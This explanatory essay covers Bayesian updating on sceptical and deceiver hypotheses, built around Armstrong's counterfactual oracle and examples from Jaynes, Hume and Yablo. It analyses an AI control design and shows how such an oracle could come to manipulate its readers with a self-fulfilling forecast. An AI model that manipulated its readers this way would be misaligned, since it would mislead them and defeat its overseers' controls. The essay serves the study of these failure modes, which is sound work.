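# Cartesian Demons and Other Sceptical Hypotheses in Agents That Suppose an Unlikely Event

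## Sceptical hypotheses and how an agent updates its beliefs

A sceptical hypothesis is one on which most of an agent's evidence is misleading, for example because the agent is dreaming, living in a simulation or being deceived. Philosophers mostly discuss such hypotheses to ask whether people know what they think they know. These hypotheses also matter for predicting what an agent will do. They are normally too improbable to make a difference, but some ways of building or instructing an agent make it disregard the ordinary explanation of its evidence. The agent then has to assign that explanation's probability to other hypotheses, including sceptical ones.

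*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes the counterfactual oracle, a design meant to produce useful predictions without giving the AI an incentive to manipulate the people who read them. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. The operators ask it for a quantity, such as a share price in three months' time, and it outputs an answer. A chance event then determines whether they read the answer. Usually, they switch the oracle off with a reward of zero before reading it. With some small probability, they never see the answer, and an automated system hides it, waits for the true value, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was. Because the oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, its best policy is to report the value it would expect if nobody read it.

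Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way on 26 fictional companies whose profits depended partly on the forecast. For example, a company that would earn 6 with no public forecast earned 7.8 if the public saw a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw its forecast, but never when people did, because it kept predicting what the company would earn with no public forecast. Someone who looked only at the forecasts would conclude that the network believed nobody would see them. This is an as-if belief, meaning one that would explain an agent's choices whether or not the agent holds it.

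The operators in this design switch the oracle off before they read its answer, so it never learns that anyone reads it. Suppose they leave a much more capable oracle running with the same reward, and an hour later it receives a note thanking it for the forecast and asking for a revised figure. The operators would then need to predict both what it will believe and what it will do. It might lose interest, since it earns no reward for an answer that people read, or it might carry on as before. It might also act as if the note were forged, or as if the answer had been hidden but somebody had read it anyway, perhaps through a leak.

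### Conditioning and expected utility

The prior of a hypothesis is its probability before the agent takes a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The agent gets from one to the other by conditioning, which means discarding the possibilities that the evidence excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Belief revision as probability elimination*, illustrates the rule with a search for socks. The searcher thinks there is an 80% chance that her socks are in a dresser with eight equally likely drawers, and a 20% chance that they are somewhere else in the room. Each drawer therefore starts with 10%. She opens six and finds nothing, which leaves 10 percentage points for each of the two unopened drawers and 20 for the rest of the room. Rescaling these 40 points to 100 gives each unopened drawer 25%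 and the rest of the room 50%.

Conditioning removes some possibilities without changing the relative probabilities of those that remain. The rest of the room was twice as likely as the seventh drawer before the search, and it remains twice as likely afterwards.

Most evidence excludes a hypothesis only in part, and for that one needs the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Yudkowsky's other example is a king who thinks a visitor 20% likely to be an assassin. He puts the chance that she carries a dagger at 90% if she is one and 30% if she isn't. His guards search her and find a dagger. Of the 20 points on "assassin", 18 survive; of the 80 on "innocent", 24 do. The posterior is 18/42, about 43%. It is often easier to work with odds, and the rule is then a single multiplication:

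posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of the likelihoods

For the king that is 1:4 times 3:1, which gives 3:4.

Yudkowsky's sock example stops with two drawers unopened. If those are empty too, the probability that the socks are elsewhere in the room rises to 100%. A careful searcher, though, would have reserved a little probability for less likely explanations, say one in a thousand that she looked straight at the socks and missed them, and one in a million that a housemate is moving them from drawer to drawer ahead of her. These are negligible beside the 20% for the rest of the room. But if the rest of the room is ruled out, by whatever means, the overlooked-socks explanation gets about 99.9% and the housemate explanation gets the other 0.1%. If she then tips every drawer out onto the floor, so that she could not have overlooked anything, the housemate explanation gets 100%. Nothing has made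 it more plausible in itself, and it became certain only because its original one-in-a-million probability was rescaled after the alternatives were eliminated.

The housemate hypothesis is a modest example of a deceiver hypothesis, meaning any hypothesis that someone or something arranged the evidence to mislead. The priors and likelihoods of the remaining hypotheses together determine which is most probable.

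Beliefs alone don't settle what an agent does. The usual assumption is that it picks the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the quantity as the credence-weighted average of the utility of the possible outcomes, credence being the agent's own degree of belief. When only two possibilities matter, X and not-X, the expected utility of an action α is

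EU(α) = P(X) · u(α if X) + P(not-X) · u(α if not-X)

When six drawers are empty, finding the socks is still worth 10 to the searcher, turning over the whole room lowers her utility by 4, and opening a drawer lowers it by 1. Searching the room has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1. Opening the next drawer has an expected utility of 0.25 × 10 − 1 = 1.5, so she opens it, although she thinks the socks are more likely to be elsewhere. Predicting her choice requires knowing both what she believes and what she wants, and different combinations of beliefs and wants can produce the same choice.

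### The Cartesian demon

In the first of his *Meditations*, Descartes imagined an evil demon powerful enough to produce any experience. Philosophers have since used this Cartesian demon as the extreme case of a deceiver hypothesis. In *The Genealogy of Demonology*, a dissertation on the history of the idea, Leitz (2022) defines a demon scenario as one in which some broad or important class of real-world truths is false, and which no evidence can distinguish from the real world. The most popular modern example is the brain in a vat, which a computer feeds with all the experiences of an ordinary life.

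The ancient sceptics did not appeal to a demon. Cicero discussed dreams, madness and identical twins, and Sextus Empiricus asked how anyone knows whether to trust waking experience over dreaming. The Persian theologian al-Ghazali went further and imagined that waking life might itself be a dream, from which people wake when they die. Medieval Christian theologians developed the idea of total deception while arguing about what an omnipotent God could do. On Leitz's account, they had no sceptical purpose, and sceptics adopted the argument only after Descartes.

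An ordinary dream is not a demon scenario by Leitz's definition. Clock faces and printed text are unstable in dreams, so a dreamer who thinks to check them can often tell that she is dreaming. The searcher could likewise catch her housemate with a camera. No check can detect a perfect demon because, in Leitz's Bayesian terms, every observation is exactly as probable with the demon as without it, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

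The demon hypothesis predicts an agent's experience as well as the ordinary world does, so experience does not change the odds between them. An agent that starts out giving the demon one chance in a trillion against the ordinary world will give it the same odds after a lifetime of experience. This is bad news for anyone who wants to prove that there is no demon, but reassuring for an agent that only has to act in the world. The demon does become more probable relative to hypotheses that predict the evidence badly. The ordinary world keeps the demon's probability low because it predicts the evidence equally well and starts out far more probable. An agent that no longer counts the ordinary world among its hypotheses loses that protection.

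### Three ways to lose the ordinary explanation

The crudest way is to set the hypothesis's prior to zero. Rescaling multiplies the prior, so no evidence can ever raise it above zero. Armstrong (2016), in *JFK was not assassinated*, imagines an agent that has a zero prior for the assassination of President Kennedy and so actually holds the false belief that it never happened. When the agent sees the films and the body, it has to conclude that the films are fake or misinterpreted and that the body is somebody else's.

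A designer can also change the agent's goals and leave its beliefs alone. The unlikely event X is called the supposed event; for the oracle, X is the erasure of its answer before anyone reads it. The designer gives the agent the same fixed utility in every world where X does not happen, whatever the agent does there. The not-X term in the formula for expected utility is then the same for every action, so only the X term affects the agent's choice, as long as the agent has no influence over X itself. Armstrong's post *Utility vs Probability* shows more generally that doubling the stakes in the X worlds changes an agent's choices exactly as doubling the odds of X would, and this method is the limiting case. Armstrong liked the method because it keeps the agent's beliefs accurate. He thought false beliefs were dangerous to give an AI, partly because they may not be stable. In the discussion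 under *an oracle standard trick*, where he recommends the method for oracles, he adds that a system can act as if nobody had read its message without believing it.

The remaining way is to instruct the agent to suppose that the ordinary explanation is false and to reason from there. People often do this. In a flood exercise, a planner may be told to assume that the dam has burst, and she can plan the evacuation from a dry street without having to explain why it is dry. If she were a literal-minded Bayesian who conditioned on both the burst dam and everything she could see, she would have to explain it, and she would soon suspect that someone had diverted the water. She avoids this because she knows which observations to set aside for the exercise, and it is not obvious how to give an artificial agent the same knowledge.

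Asking these agents about the thank-you note would show how they differ. An oracle with a zero prior on ordinary delivery would deny that its answer had been delivered in the ordinary way. If the designer had altered its goals instead, the oracle would correctly report that people had almost certainly read the answer, but it would still base its choices on the remote possibility that the erasure had happened. The instructed oracle would also say that people had read the answer, and would add that it had been told to assume otherwise.

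An ordinary Bayesian agent gives some prior probability to ordinary delivery, cares what happens in the worlds where it occurs, and has no orders to ignore them. It therefore changes its mind when it sees contrary evidence, meaning observations it would expect if X had not happened and would find very surprising if X had. In an example with invented numbers, erasure happens one time in a thousand. If people read the answer, the chance of a thank-you note is a half. If the system erased the answer, a note could still arrive because a copy had leaked to investors, with a chance of one in a million, or because somebody was testing the oracle with a forgery, with a chance of one in ten million. Once the note has arrived, the odds of erasure are about two in a billion. The agent concludes that people read its answer, and leaks and forgeries remain negligible.

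An agent that cares only about the erasure worlds calculates its probabilities within that two-billionths. There the probability of a leak is 10/11 and that of a forgery is 1/11, so the agent acts mostly as if a copy had leaked. This would matter a good deal in Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy market. Their rule sets a company's profit at 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the published forecast, so for a company that would have earned 6, only a forecast of 10.5 makes itself come true. An oracle that acts as if nobody is reading forecasts 6. If it acts as if investors are certain to read its revised figure through a leak, and the automated system will still reward accuracy, it has a strong incentive to forecast 10.5. The design was meant to remove any incentive to influence readers in this way.

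An ordinary agent can also come to believe in a deceiver. It does so when deception explains what it has seen better than the honest explanations do, while it still considers those explanations possible.

### Where the problem came up

Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, developed these designs while looking for ways to control AI systems. He came up with 16 ideas on a solitary retreat sponsored by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and published them one by one in early 2015, with an index titled *New(ish) AI control ideas* (2015). Several of them rely on an event that will almost certainly not happen. *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (Armstrong, 2015) gives the general method. The designer picks a random event that the AI cannot manipulate, such as a chaotic process or a past event whose recorded result nobody has yet revealed. The designer then makes something important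 depend on it, such as whether an oracle's answer survives to be read, and sets the probabilities so that one outcome is almost certain and the other is possible but very unlikely. The unlikely outcome serves as the counterfactual. Armstrong ends the post by asking for problems with this method.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, wrote in the comments that conditioning on extremely improbable events "can lead to strange beliefs (e.g. skeptical hypotheses)", which limits how improbable the event can safely be. He doubted that a model of the world confident enough to rule out sceptical hypotheses would solve the problem, because he thought it would make the agent's behaviour strange in a different way. He also thought the distinction between beliefs and goals mattered little. He said that an AI that wrongly believes some explosives will never go off has "formally identical behavior"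 to one that merely decides by what would happen if they never did. If he is right, the second AI's accurate beliefs don't protect it, because it would act on the same strange conclusions as the first.

Christiano gave no calculation, and he thought a different difficulty was more serious. Armstrong had proposed a button that sets off the explosives with probability 99.9999%, and an agent that plans for the 0.0001% chance that it fails. If such a reliable button did fail, the people in charge would probably panic and turn the machine off anyway, so the agent would be planning around their panic. Armstrong accepts the point in *humans get different counterfactuals*, where he says that people who see a very improbable event may well decide that all their models are wrong. An agent that supposes such an event therefore has to predict the behaviour of people who are considering odd explanations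 of their own.

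## Calculating which explanations remain after strong evidence

We used the same procedure for the search for the socks and the oracle's thank-you note, and it works for any agent and any evidence. We list the hypotheses that could account for the evidence E, including those in which somebody faked it, and multiply each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood. We then remove the hypotheses that the agent cannot or will not consider, and rescale the remaining products so that they sum to one.

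An ordinary agent doesn't exclude any explanations. An agent excludes the ordinary explanation if it gives that explanation a prior of zero or is instructed to ignore it. An agent that cares only about the worlds where X happens excludes the ordinary explanation when choosing what to do.

### When a deceiver overtakes the ordinary X-world

Suppose the oracle's operators have reduced the probability of erasure to one in a million. The oracle gives its answer, then all afternoon receives messages that discuss its forecast in detail. X is still the erasure of the answer, and the messages are the contrary evidence E.

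If X did not happen, people read the answer, and in this example the messages were then certain to arrive. If X did happen, the system erased the answer, and there are two possibilities. In the ordinary X-world, N, nobody is trying to fool the oracle. N has a prior of 10⁻⁶, and the messages have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ in it, because it would take a freak combination of leaks and misdirected messages to produce them. In the deceiver's world, D, somebody fabricated all the messages to convince the oracle that people had read the answer. Very few people would have both the means and a reason to do that, so D has a prior of 10⁻¹², but if D is true then the messages are certain.

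| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of E | Product | Posterior | Share within X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not-X: people read the answer | 0.999999 | 1 | 0.999999 | all but about 10⁻¹² | crossed out |
| N: erasure, no deceiver | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁶ | about 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.01% |
| D: erasure and a deceiver | 10⁻¹² | 1 | 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻¹² | 99.99% |

At the end of the afternoon, an ordinary agent still gives a deceiver a probability of about one in a trillion. An agent confined to the X worlds started at one in a million and now gives the deceiver a probability of 99.99%.

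The deceiver (D) and the ordinary explanation (not-X) predict the messages equally well, so the odds between them stay at one to a trillion. But N's product fell from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁶. D's share within X grew only because its rivals there had lost nearly all their probability, and because the agent, by supposing X, had already excluded not-X, which would have kept D's probability small.

The general condition can be read off the table. Among the worlds where X happened, D overtakes N when

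P(D) · P(E|D) > P(N) · P(E|N)

or, after dividing through,

P(D) / P(N) > P(E|N) / P(E|D)

The left side is how many times more probable the ordinary X-world, N, was than the deceiver before the evidence. The right side is how many times better the deceiver hypothesis predicts the evidence than N does. Here the left side is a million and the right side is ten billion, so the deceiver ends up 10,000 times more probable than N, which gives the figure of 99.99%. The two would be equally probable after evidence that N produces one time in a million. After a single short note, which N might produce one time in ten thousand, N would still be a hundred times more probable.

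The agent reaches the same conclusion whether it rules out not-X before or after it sees the messages. If the designer sets the prior of not-X to zero at the start, the agent assigns a probability of about one in a million to an afternoon of such messages, and nearly all of that probability comes from D. The agent is therefore disposed from the start to conclude that someone is deceiving it if such messages arrive. If the designer asked it at that stage whether anyone was deceiving it, the answer would be reassuring. To discover the disposition, the designer would have to ask what the agent would believe given E.

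It also doesn't matter how we divide the improbability of a deceiver between its prior and its likelihood. We could replace D with the vaguer hypothesis that somebody is deceiving the oracle in some way. That hypothesis might have a prior of 10⁻⁹, but a deceiver with no particular plan might send these messages only one time in a thousand, so the product is again 10⁻¹².

The most probable hypothesis within X need not involve deception. In the thank-you note example, this comparison favoured a leak over a forgery by ten to one. Several deceiver hypotheses can together overtake N even when none would do so alone, because their products add. If the list contains no deceivers, N receives all the probability within X, however badly it predicts the evidence, and the calculation will not show that a hypothesis is missing.

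### Jaynes on the telepathy experiments

The physicist E. T. Jaynes found a missing hypothesis of this kind in the literature on telepathy. *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory*, analyses card-guessing experiments that Samuel Soal and Frederick Bateman reported in 1954. Their subject, Gloria Stewart, had to guess which of five cards another person was looking at. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time, or 7,420 times in 37,100 trials on average, with a standard deviation of 77. Stewart reportedly made 9,410 correct guesses (25.36%), which is 25.8 standard deviations above that average.

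The probability of exactly that total by chance is about 3.15 × 10⁻¹³⁹, a figure that the LessWrong post *miracles and why not to believe them* takes from the book. Any exact total out of 37,100 is fairly improbable, so the number means little until one compares it with the likelihood on another hypothesis. If Stewart had a telepathic ability that made her right 25.36% of the time, the probability of exactly 9,410 hits would be about one in 210. The data therefore favour telepathy over chance by a factor of more than 10¹³⁶. Jaynes warns that the bell curve approximation is wrong by more than eight orders of magnitude this far out in the tail, and that the error makes Stewart look even more remarkable.

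A researcher who starts with an open mind and considers only telepathy and chance ends up with a probability for telepathy that has over a hundred nines after the decimal point, and will think anyone who still doubts is being irrational. Jaynes replies that the doubters also consider other hypotheses, such as that somebody made mistakes in the records, that Stewart used a small mirror for fun, that the experimenters left out her bad days, or that somebody falsified the whole experiment. He calls all of these "deception", although the first involves no deceiver in the ordinary sense, and supposes there might be a hundred such hypotheses worth considering.

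Write P for a prior and L for a likelihood, with T for telepathy, C for chance and i for each of the deception hypotheses. Then

P(T | data) = P_T L_T / (P_T L_T + P_C L_C + Σ P_i L_i)

The chance term is negligible because L_C is so small. Jaynes assumes that deception could produce the reported score about as easily as real telepathy could, in which case the remaining likelihoods cancel:

P(T | data) ≈ P_T / (P_T + Σ P_i)

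The card results cancel out of the calculation, leaving only the priors. Telepathy becomes probable only if its prior exceeds the combined prior of every form of deception, and Jaynes thought each single form more plausible than telepathy. He put telepathy at −100 decibels on a logarithmic scale, which means odds of one to ten billion. If, for illustration, each of his hundred deception hypotheses has a prior of one in a hundred million, their combined prior is one in a million. The posterior probability of telepathy is then about one in ten thousand, and deception accounts for the other 99.99%.

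The reported score therefore changes a sceptic's mind about the experimenters. A modest score would have left chance as a plausible explanation, and deception would have stayed improbable. A spectacular score eliminates chance, and nearly all of chance's probability goes to deception. The sceptic is an ordinary agent who has kept all its hypotheses, so its posterior for deception is a real belief, unlike the share within X of the agent in the table. Both results come from comparing the explanations that remain.

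Jaynes admits that his model is naive because it treats the trials as independent. After a few hundred trials with too many hits, a sensible observer would suspect a systematic cause and expect the excess to continue. He says that allowing for this would change the numbers but not the conclusion. The model's assumption that deception and telepathy make the data equally likely matters more, because if the two hypotheses predict different results, the evidence can distinguish between them.

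He gives an example from his work with his student G. L. Bretthorst. They had developed a way of estimating frequencies that improved on the standard method by orders of magnitude. He thinks people would have believed a claimed improvement of 50% at once. Instead, readers thought it more probable that the two were charlatans than that any method could be so good. They then gave away their programs, so doubters could try the method on data of their own choosing. A fraudulent method would have been unlikely to work on such data, so each success was evidence against deception, and people eventually accepted the method.

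Reasoning this way can still lead to a false conclusion. Jaynes recalls that educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore. They and Laplace changed their minds after a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could examine. The earlier disbelief was reasonable given their low priors, but the reports were true.

### What investigators later found in Soal's records

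Soal did cheat, although the best-known proof concerns his tests of Basil Shackleton between 1941 and 1943, not the subject whose scores Jaynes used. Scott (1988), in *From the archive*, recounts how the Shackleton experiments lost their reputation. A participant, Gretl Albert, had said that she saw Soal changing ones into fours and fives on a record sheet. In 1973 Scott and a colleague, P. Haskell, found statistical signs of such changes in three of the 40 Shackleton sittings, including the one Albert had described. The changes could account for all of the apparent telepathic effect in those three sittings.

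Betty Markwick, a statistician, published stronger evidence in 1978. She found that long runs of Soal's supposedly random target digits repeated runs from earlier sessions. Some repeats contained extra digits, nearly all of which were hits. The Society for Psychical Research's *Dr Soal*, a notice of a later study, confirms that her critique dealt with the Shackleton score sheets. *The ESP Experiments of Soal* quotes her broader conclusion that all of Soal's card-guessing series "must, as the evidence stands, be discredited."

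Direct evidence about the Stewart experiments came much later. In 2000 Donald West asked Markwick to help him examine the records, and they published their results in 2018. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal*, most of the score sheets and nearly all of the guess sheets were altered copies, some with crude imitations of witnesses' signatures. When they showed Bateman one of the copies, he said his signature on it was forged. On the few original score sheets, Soal had changed many target digits to hide that his targets contained too few repeated digits. Those changes did not affect the total score, but Markwick also noticed that some of the target digits that produced hits had odd ink, depth or alignment, and West could pick out the same digits independently.

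Markwick's explanation is a reconstruction in which Soal swapped in false guess sheets during the sessions, with guesses chosen to match places where he had left the target digits faint or easy to alter. The sheets look like originals for four sessions in which Stewart was in Antwerp and the senders were in London. But she posted her guesses to Soal, who could have opened the envelopes before Bateman saw them. The encyclopedia counts over 33,000 guesses under Stewart's usual conditions, compared with 37,100 in Jaynes's calculation, and concludes that none of the Stewart results are trustworthy.

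If the total score was equally likely under fraud and telepathy, it could not be evidence for one over the other. The sheets could provide such evidence, because telepathy gives no reason to expect the digits that produce hits to look different from their neighbours. Using the score alone, Jaynes had correctly calculated that deception was more probable than telepathy, but his calculation could not show which of the hundred forms of deception had taken place.

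### Hume's maxim and the careless newspaper

David Hume made a similar comparison in his eighteenth-century essay "Of Miracles". When someone claims to have seen a dead man restored to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that this person is lying or has been deceived, or that the event happened. His maxim is that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact" it reports.

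Richard Price, the minister who had published Bayes's theorem, objected that the improbability of an event does not make witnesses less reliable. He argued that if a certain kind of witness is wrong one time in ten, then whatever such a witness reports has a probability of nine in ten, however improbable it was beforehand. In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, Millican tests both positions on newspaper reports and finds that neither holds in general.

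In his first case, a newspaper reports a daily draw with four outcomes, each a hundred times less likely than the one before. The newspaper is right 97% of the time, and its errors are split evenly among the three wrong outcomes. A report of the most likely outcome is almost certainly true, but a report of the least likely is true less than one time in ten thousand, because the newspaper prints that outcome by mistake far more often than it occurs. So Price is wrong to think that a witness gives every event the same probability.

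A large lottery goes the other way. Suppose that there are 10,000 tickets and that the clerk who takes down the winning number is right 99% of the time, and otherwise writes a wrong number at random. The paper reports that your ticket has won. The clerk's chance of error is 1%, which is a hundred times greater than your chance of winning, so on the most natural reading of Hume's maxim you should not believe it. But that compares your win with errors of every kind, and almost all of those errors would have produced some other number. The two cases that matter are these:

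- your ticket won and the paper reported it correctly: 0.0001 × 0.99 = 0.000099
- your ticket lost and the clerk happened to write down its number: 0.9999 × 0.01 × 1/9,999 = 0.000001

The first is 99 times as probable as the second, so you can be 99% confident that you have won, as Price would have said.

Millican repairs the maxim by comparing the event with a false report of that particular event. Let m be the prior of the event, t the chance that the report appears if the event happened, and f the chance that the report appears if it did not. The event is more probable than not when

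m · t > (1 − m) · f

This is the dominance condition with the event and the false report in place of D and N. As long as the event is less likely to happen than to go unreported if it did happen (m < 1 − t), the inequality can hold only if f is smaller than m. Millican expresses this in his version of the maxim, which requires a false report of that kind to be even less probable than the event itself.

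The lottery also shows how a deceiver hypothesis can rival the honest explanation despite a small prior. A careless clerk spreads his errors over 9,999 numbers, so any given error is unlikely to produce yours. A clerk who wants to trick you will print your number every time, which makes the likelihood under that hypothesis close to 1. The hypothesis therefore needs a prior of only about one in ten thousand to match the honest explanation. If you know that a friend of yours works at the newspaper and enjoys practical jokes, the prior for a trick is higher, and it is probably too early to spend the money.

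A religious believer can make a different reply to Hume. She accepts that the dead normally stay dead, but says God made an exception. Uniform experience of other deaths does not count against this, since she also expects those people to stay dead. As with Descartes's demon, the argument then depends on the priors and on how often people tell false stories of that type. Millican thinks Hume's better case rests on the long history of miracle reports that failed under examination and on people's fondness for passing them on.

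Hume, like Jaynes, lets the reasoner reject the improbable event. But an agent that supposes X must regard every report against X as misleading, and can only ask how the report came about.

### If the agent is unsure of the evidence

The calculations so far treat E as certain once the agent has observed it, but real observations are often uncertain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, and *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo, 2026) explains it with Jeffrey's example of a cloth seen by candlelight. Before looking, the observer gives the cloth a 30% chance of being green, 30% blue and 40% violet. Afterwards, she gives these colours chances of 70%, 25% and 5%. She is not certain of any colour, and Jeffrey doubted that any statement could capture exactly what her glimpse was like, so she has nothing to condition on.

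Under Jeffrey's rule, she takes the probability of any other hypothesis H given each colour and averages these with her new probabilities as weights:

P_new(H) = Σ P_new(E_i) · P_old(H | E_i)

If she thinks a green cloth is 90% likely to be cotton, a blue one 50% and a violet one 10%, her probability that this cloth is cotton rises from 46% to 76%. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one of the weights is 1.

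The agent that supposes X might finish the afternoon only 99% sure that the messages arrived, with a 1% chance that it misread its inputs. The deceiver's probability is still 99.99% if the messages arrived, and zero if they did not, because in this example the deceiver was certain to send them. The weighted average is 98.99%. The rule does not change the probabilities conditional on E, so a small doubt about E lowers the deceiver's probability only slightly.

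Jeffrey's rule takes the agent's 99% confidence as given, even if the evidence doesn't justify it. Before the afternoon, this agent thought there was about one chance in a million that such messages would arrive. To become 99% sure that they did, it needs an experience that is about a hundred million times more probable if they arrived than if they didn't. If the experience is only a hundred times more probable, the agent should raise the probability of the messages to about one in ten thousand and conclude that it has almost certainly misread something.

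The ordinary X-world can thus also produce the experience through misreading, so N's likelihood must include the probability of misreading. If the agent would have an experience like this one time in a thousand through some fault of its own, N's product is 10⁻⁹ and the deceiver's is still 10⁻¹², so N is still a thousand times more probable. The deceiver in the example becomes more probable than N only if the chance of such a fault is below one in a million. A blurred glimpse doesn't make the chance that low, but a long correspondence that the agent can reread and check might.

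A designer could undo this protection by accident. If a separate perception component reports that the messages are 99% certain, and the rest of the system applies Jeffrey's rule to that number without comparing it with the agent's earlier expectations, the agent must accept the messages and then explain them. It will settle on the deceiver even where the evidence was only good enough to suggest a misreading. Yablo mentions a familiar complaint that the rule treats observation as a black box, which is harmful in this case.

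### If learning the evidence gives a hint about its cause

Yablo's own proposal goes further by allowing even the probabilities conditional on E to change when the agent learns E. In his main example, Al and Betty each toss a coin, and you learn that at least one landed heads. The prior probability of that was 3/4 and the prior probability of two heads was 1/4, so conditioning gives two heads a probability of 1/3.

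That answer is right if both coins landed behind a curtain and somebody then held up a sign saying that at least one came up heads. Suppose instead that you see the left-hand coin land heads, but can't tell whether it is Al's or Betty's, and the right-hand one is hidden. You have again learned that at least one coin landed heads, and you still don't know whose. But the hidden coin has an even chance of being heads, so the probability of two heads is now 1/2. In a third version, the curtain closes and reopens, and you again see a coin showing heads, which may or may not be the same one. Depending on how alike the coins looked in the two sightings, the probability of two heads might then be 3/4 or more.

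Yablo's explanation is that a statement can be true in several ways, and that observation often gives a hint about which of them obtains. Conditioning on the statement alone ignores the hint. His rule, which he calls active conditioning, averages over the facts that the act of observation may have put in front of the learner:

P_new(H) = Σ P_new(the observation showed fact s) · P_old(H | the observation showed fact s)

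In another of Yablo's examples, a doctor says that your ankle is sprained, or sprained and broken. This is logically equivalent to saying that it is sprained, so if sprains and breaks are independent, conditioning leaves the probability of a break at its earlier 50%. Most patients would start to worry, and on Yablo's rule they would be right to. If it is equally likely that the doctor saw only a sprain and that she saw both injuries, the probability of a break is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1, or 75%.

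A defender of ordinary conditioning can reasonably answer that the learner should condition on everything she has learned. In the second coin case she knows that the left-hand coin landed heads, and conditioning on that gives 1/2 without a new rule. The patient can likewise condition on the fact that the doctor bothered to mention a break. Yablo grants that nothing is definitively wrong with this answer, but objects that a full description of how the evidence arrived would often be impossibly complicated, and that nobody has prior probabilities for two heads given every detail of a theatre, a curtain and a pair of glimpses. His objection is fair for people, who need a rule they can follow, but it has less force when the purpose is to work out what an idealised agent would believe, since one can then stipulate the probabilities.

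Yablo does not discuss deceivers, but his rule would seem to help the oracle if the afternoon's messages appeared to show a leak. The agent could then give most of the weight to a leak, and the deceiver would not get its 99.99%. But the messages look like the work of people who read the answer in the ordinary way, which is the explanation the agent has ruled out. With no hint to choose between an unlikely series of leaks and a deceiver, the agent can take the weights only from its old probabilities, which again give the deceiver 99.99%.

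The comparison would be different if one of the messages mentioned that a technician had copied the answer before the system erased it. Including that sentence in E would change the likelihoods, because a forger trying to convince the oracle that no erasure took place would have little reason to write it. If a forger would write it only one time in a hundred thousand, while a leak on this scale would almost always produce a remark like it, the odds would go from ten thousand to one in favour of deception to about ten to one against it.

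## Setting prior probabilities for deceivers

The example of the oracle's afternoon used an invented prior of one in a trillion for the deceiver, and the result depended on it. With a prior of 10⁻¹⁷, the freak series of leaks would have been ten times more probable than the forgery. A designer who wants to apply the dominance condition to a real agent needs a way to choose this prior.

### Cromwell's rule

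The simplest proposal, giving deceivers a probability of zero, violates Cromwell's rule. Under this rule, no contingent hypothesis, meaning one that could be true or false without contradiction, should have a probability of exactly zero or one. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the Church of Scotland in 1650 and begged its members to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Lindley recommended keeping a little probability for the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese, because otherwise astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change your mind.

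The rule should apply to deceivers mainly because some of them exist. A researcher who gave fraud a prior of zero would have had to attribute the odd ink on Soal's score sheets to chance. An oracle that gave forgery a prior of zero would accept any forged message it received as genuine.

Even a very small positive prior can let a demon become the leading explanation once the ordinary one is ruled out. Breaking the rule by setting that prior to zero would only shift the probability to the next explanation, such as a fault in the agent's own memory, and the designer would have to think of every bad explanation in advance. The rule also has a mathematical limit. A dart can land on any of infinitely many exact points on a board, and they cannot all have the same positive probability. The rule can hold only for hypotheses that could be put in a list, and if the list is infinite, the probabilities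 must shrink towards zero along it.

Cromwell's rule doesn't determine the prior either, since one in a hundred and one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ both satisfy it. In *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, Michael Huemer (2016) grants that he has a nonzero probability of being a brain in a vat, but calls this boring because practically everything does. He is more interested in why the probability is so low.

### Measuring simplicity in bits

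Many people think that simpler hypotheses deserve higher priors. A description-length prior quantifies this by giving a hypothesis whose shortest binary description has L bits a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the prior. If a deceiver hypothesis needs k more bits than its rival, its prior is 2⁻ᵏ times its rival's. Forty extra bits, the length of just five characters of ordinary computer text, make it about 10⁻¹² times its rival's.

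The dominance condition is easy to use in this form. In the oracle example, the ordinary X-world started about 20 bits ahead of the deceiver, and the messages then favoured the deceiver by about 33 bits, so the deceiver finished 13 bits ahead.

The most general prior of this kind is the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Imagine a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it a program made of random coin tosses. The Solomonoff prior of a sequence of observations x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

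M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x, excluding programs that only add unused bits to a shorter one, and |p| is the length of p in bits. Each program is a hypothesis about where the observations come from. Conditioning removes the programs that failed to match past observations, and the remaining programs predict the next one, with the shortest given the most weight.

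No computer can calculate M exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has run for a long time without output will ever print anything. A real agent has to approximate M, and different computable approximations do not always converge to the same predictions, however much data they are given.

The prior also depends on the programming language. A language with a very short command for "demon" gives demon hypotheses shorter programs and therefore higher priors. The usual defence is that a fixed-length program can translate any universal language into any other, so the choice of language changes priors by a limited factor that enough data will outweigh. This is true for predictions, but no data can change the odds between a perfect demon and the ordinary world, so any advantage the language gives the demon is permanent.

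The choice of language can also matter for an agent that acts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a Solomonoff-style prior to choose its actions, follow any given computable policy. The agent starts out convinced that departing from the policy would be disastrous, so it never does, and never collects the data that would correct this belief. The paper suggests making the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior.

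### Why the real world is a better explanation

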